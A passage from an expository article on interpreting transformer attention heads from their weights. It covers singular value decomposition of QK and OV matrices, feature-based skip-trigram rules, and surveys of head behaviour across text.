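The adjustment makes sense if the first MLP layer works partly as a second embedding, turning each token's vector into a form that later heads are trained to read. Like the old table, the new one has one fixed column per token and factors through the head's 64 or so dimensions, so the eigenvalue test for copying still works on it.

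A significant drawback of this repair is that the table is no longer a product of weight matrices, because the MLP layer is nonlinear. Computing it requires running part of the model on every token in the vocabulary. This is practical, as it was for the zero-layer model, because each input is a single token.

It is also only an approximation, because it skips the first attention layer. The first MLP layer normally reads each token after the attention heads have added information from its neighbours. If head 7 has just moved " sap" to the position of "iens", the MLP layer's output there will reflect both pieces, but the table's column for "iens" reflects only "iens". However, Elhelo and Geva found that their scores carry over to subjects made of several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the scores' correlation with the head's output was about as high as for single tokens,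 or higher.

Another problem is that Elhelo and Geva got better results with the raw embeddings for one model, Llama-3.1 70B. They therefore couldn't tell from the weights alone which vocabulary to use, and someone reading an unfamiliar model would have to try both.

### Singular vectors

A head's matrices also have directions of their own, which one can compute without choosing tokens or anything else for the rows and columns. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. For a head of dimension 64,

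$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_r\, q_r k_r^T \qquad W_{OV} = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \omega_r\, o_r v_r^T$$

The vectors within each of the four sets have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the singular values $\lambda_r$ and $\omega_r$ give the strength of each piece. The attention score then becomes

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_r \lambda_r\, (q_r^T x_i)(k_r^T x_j)$$

The $r$-th piece contributes a large positive amount only if the destination vector lines up with $q_r$ and the source vector with $k_r$, or if both line up with the opposite directions. In the OV matrix, $v_r$ is the direction the head reads from the source and $o_r$ is the direction it writes to the destination. Unlike the rows of $W_Q$, these directions depend only on the merged matrices, which makes them better candidates for interpretation.

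Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, tried to label the three strongest directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. For each direction, they gave a language model texts that activated it and asked for a description, then tested how well the description predicted which other texts would activate the direction. In head 25 of layer 11, the second query direction responds to words about festivals, and the matching key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. In one text, this head attended from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and the attention weakened when the researchers set $\lambda_2$ to zero. The head's first pair of directions has to do with places, so a single label for the head would not have covered both topics.

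Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random directions, so a good description doesn't by itself show that a direction means something. The intervention on $\lambda_2$ is better evidence, though it covers only a few examples. Their formula leaves out the rotary position embeddings that Llama uses, so it gives the exact score only when a token attends to itself.

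Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found several functions within head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, which earlier work had labelled a "name mover". The head helps to complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to". Its first singular direction marks the first token of a text. The seventh separates names from actions, with average values of 3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th responds to names, often more strongly to the first mention than to later ones.

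The researchers found these directions by training a mask on examples of the task to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. The mask kept about 9% of the directions, and the reduced model gave the same answer as the full one 77% of the time. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values instead reproduced the model's predictions much less well. The size of a direction's singular value is therefore a poor guide to its importance for a particular task, and finding a better guide required data. The method worked less well on a task about comparing numbers, where the mask kept about 5% of the directions and the reduced model matched the full one only 33% of the time.

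The most complete reading without data comes from an image model. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the OV matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder and projected the writing directions into the space that the two encoders share. They then expressed each direction as a combination of a few phrases from a large dictionary of concepts. One direction was a mixture of "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and similar phrases. They had to run the text encoder on the phrases, but they used no images.

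They tested these labels by editing the model. Waterbirds is a set of pictures of birds on backgrounds where they don't normally live, which misleads models that rely on the background. The researchers zeroed the singular values of directions whose phrases described backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest group of pictures. Removing the same number of random directions lowered both figures. Other edits helped less. For instance, strengthening directions relevant to a classification task improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

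CLIP is an unusually favourable case, because its last layers write almost directly into a space for which a text encoder provides the dictionary. Even so, 50 phrases weren't enough to fully reproduce some directions. Gentile and colleagues left the QK matrices to future work, so their method doesn't explain where these heads attend.

### Why a singular direction need not be a feature

Ahmad and colleagues admit that their assumption that singular directions correspond to meaningful operations "lacks formal justification". One problem is that singular vectors must be perpendicular and features needn't be. Suppose a head reads "French" along $(1, 0)$ and "Java" along $(0, 1)$. It writes $(1, 0)$ when it finds French text and $(0.6, 0.8)$ when it finds Java code. The matrix that does this is

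$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are about 1.26 and 0.63. The stronger component reads along $(1, 1)$ and writes along $(2, 1)$, up to length, or "French plus Java". The weaker one reads along $(1, -1)$ and writes along $(1, -2)$, or "French minus Java". Someone who labelled these directions would conclude that the head deals with foreign and programming languages in general and also contrasts the two. The decomposition is correct, but it hides the simpler description of the head as two separate rules.

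If two singular values are equal, the decomposition also isn't unique, so the directions depend on an arbitrary choice. A head can respond to more than 64 features, but each of its matrices has at most 64 singular directions, so some directions must then combine several features. Cho and colleagues accept that a direction may mix features and that one feature may be spread over several directions.

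One can avoid this by not separating the directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues treated everything a head can write as one 64-dimensional subspace, and labelled the head with the ten tokens whose unembedding vectors lie most nearly within it. The labels don't depend on how one divides the subspace, but they show only which tokens a head can raise or lower, not what makes it do so.

### Rules between learned features

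Researchers can instead describe both ends of a head's matrices using features from sparse autoencoders, which don't have to be perpendicular. Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from GPT-2 small in the form of skip-trigrams between such features. A rule might connect any Canadian city, followed later by "speaks", to a feature that predicts "English". Their method compares up to 10,000 pairs of features for each output feature of a head.

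They also looked for absence rules, in which a token has to be missing. In GPT-2's first layer, one output feature is active at "com" after an earlier "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature, so the rule is closer to "a web address without 'twitter'". Someone who looked only at texts where the feature was strongly active would probably miss this exception.

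To find such exceptions, the researchers started with the source feature that most strongly activates an output feature, and the destination feature that attends to it most. They then searched for a distractor, another source feature that gets even more attention from that destination and reduces the output feature's activation. When they put one to four copies of a distractor at the start of real texts, the output feature weakened with each copy. They give inconsistent figures for how common distractors are, from over a quarter of first-layer features to a majority of the features that skip-trigrams describe.

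These rules account for the competition for attention that Shlegeris described, and they identify what competes. The search may still miss his example, the head that Python keywords switch off, because the search looks only for distractors that push the output down, and those keywords contributed nothing to it.

Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules. One feature in the first layer gets stronger as "games" appears more often in the text. A statement about which features are present can't express this.

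The approach assumes that a head passes on the same feature that attracts its attention. This holds for a copying head, but not for a head that attends to the previous token because of its position and then passes on whether that token is an adjective. A rule for the second head would have to include both features and how they combine.

According to Jermyn and colleagues, the core remaining problem in understanding attention is explaining why models attend where they do. One obstacle is the number of feature pairs, and another is that many of the entries in a table of these pairs are interference weights. They have been experimenting with a method that learns query and key features in matched pairs. Each query feature can interact only with its matching key feature, so $n$ pairs leave $n$ interactions to read instead of $n^2$. They train the pairs to reproduce the head's attention pattern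 on text, so the method depends on data as well as on the weights.

The same team also found evidence that a single layer may be too small a unit to study on its own. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the values of the heads in two layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with two autoencoders trained on one layer each. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy. These preliminary results suggest that the two layers carry much of the same information, and that a table for one head would show only part of it.

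### Surveying heads over text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) start from inputs instead. Their interactive tool of the same name shows where a head attends across a wide range of texts, then explains individual cases by multiplying the head's weights by the features active in them. The features come from a dictionary of ten million learned from Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method had earlier traced attention from "Aunt" back to "Sally".

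One of their heads performs a loose kind of induction in poetry. It attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream". The most important pair of features in the attention score is one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break. An ordinary induction head copies in the same way but matches a token instead of a sound. A token table would need a separate entry for every rhyming pair, such as "gleam" and "dream" or "beam" and "seem".

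Another head shows why Luger and colleagues survey many texts. Earlier work had studied it because it helps measure the width of a line, and it does attend from each line break to the previous one. But it also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. These three behaviours account for most of what the researchers saw the head do. A study of line widths alone would have correctly explained one behaviour but missed the other two.

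Their hardest case shows why heads in the middle of a model can't be understood from tokens alone. The researchers wrote 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in …", each with four cities from the named country and one from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happened because the head's query and key matrices reverse the relationship between a country and its own cities. Their vectors in the residual stream are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but after the matrices have acted on them, the average is −0.47.

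In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The researchers found that an earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written features for Zambia there. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This is K-composition, as in an induction head, but here the attention depends on the meaning of the passage, which no column for the token "a" could contain.

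Work on larger models therefore went back to running them on inputs. The features come from running the model on data, and beyond the first layers, the model has to be run again to find out which features are active at a position. A complete table still wouldn't show how often a head does each thing it can do. Even with all these tools, the researchers couldn't say with confidence what two of their four main examples do in general.

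Examples can also miss limits on what a head does. The head that joins the two parts of a year seemed to do so for every year from 1000 to 1999, and the features involved were consistent with that. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown this limit. Finding it required testing every case, much like reading down a full column of a QK table.
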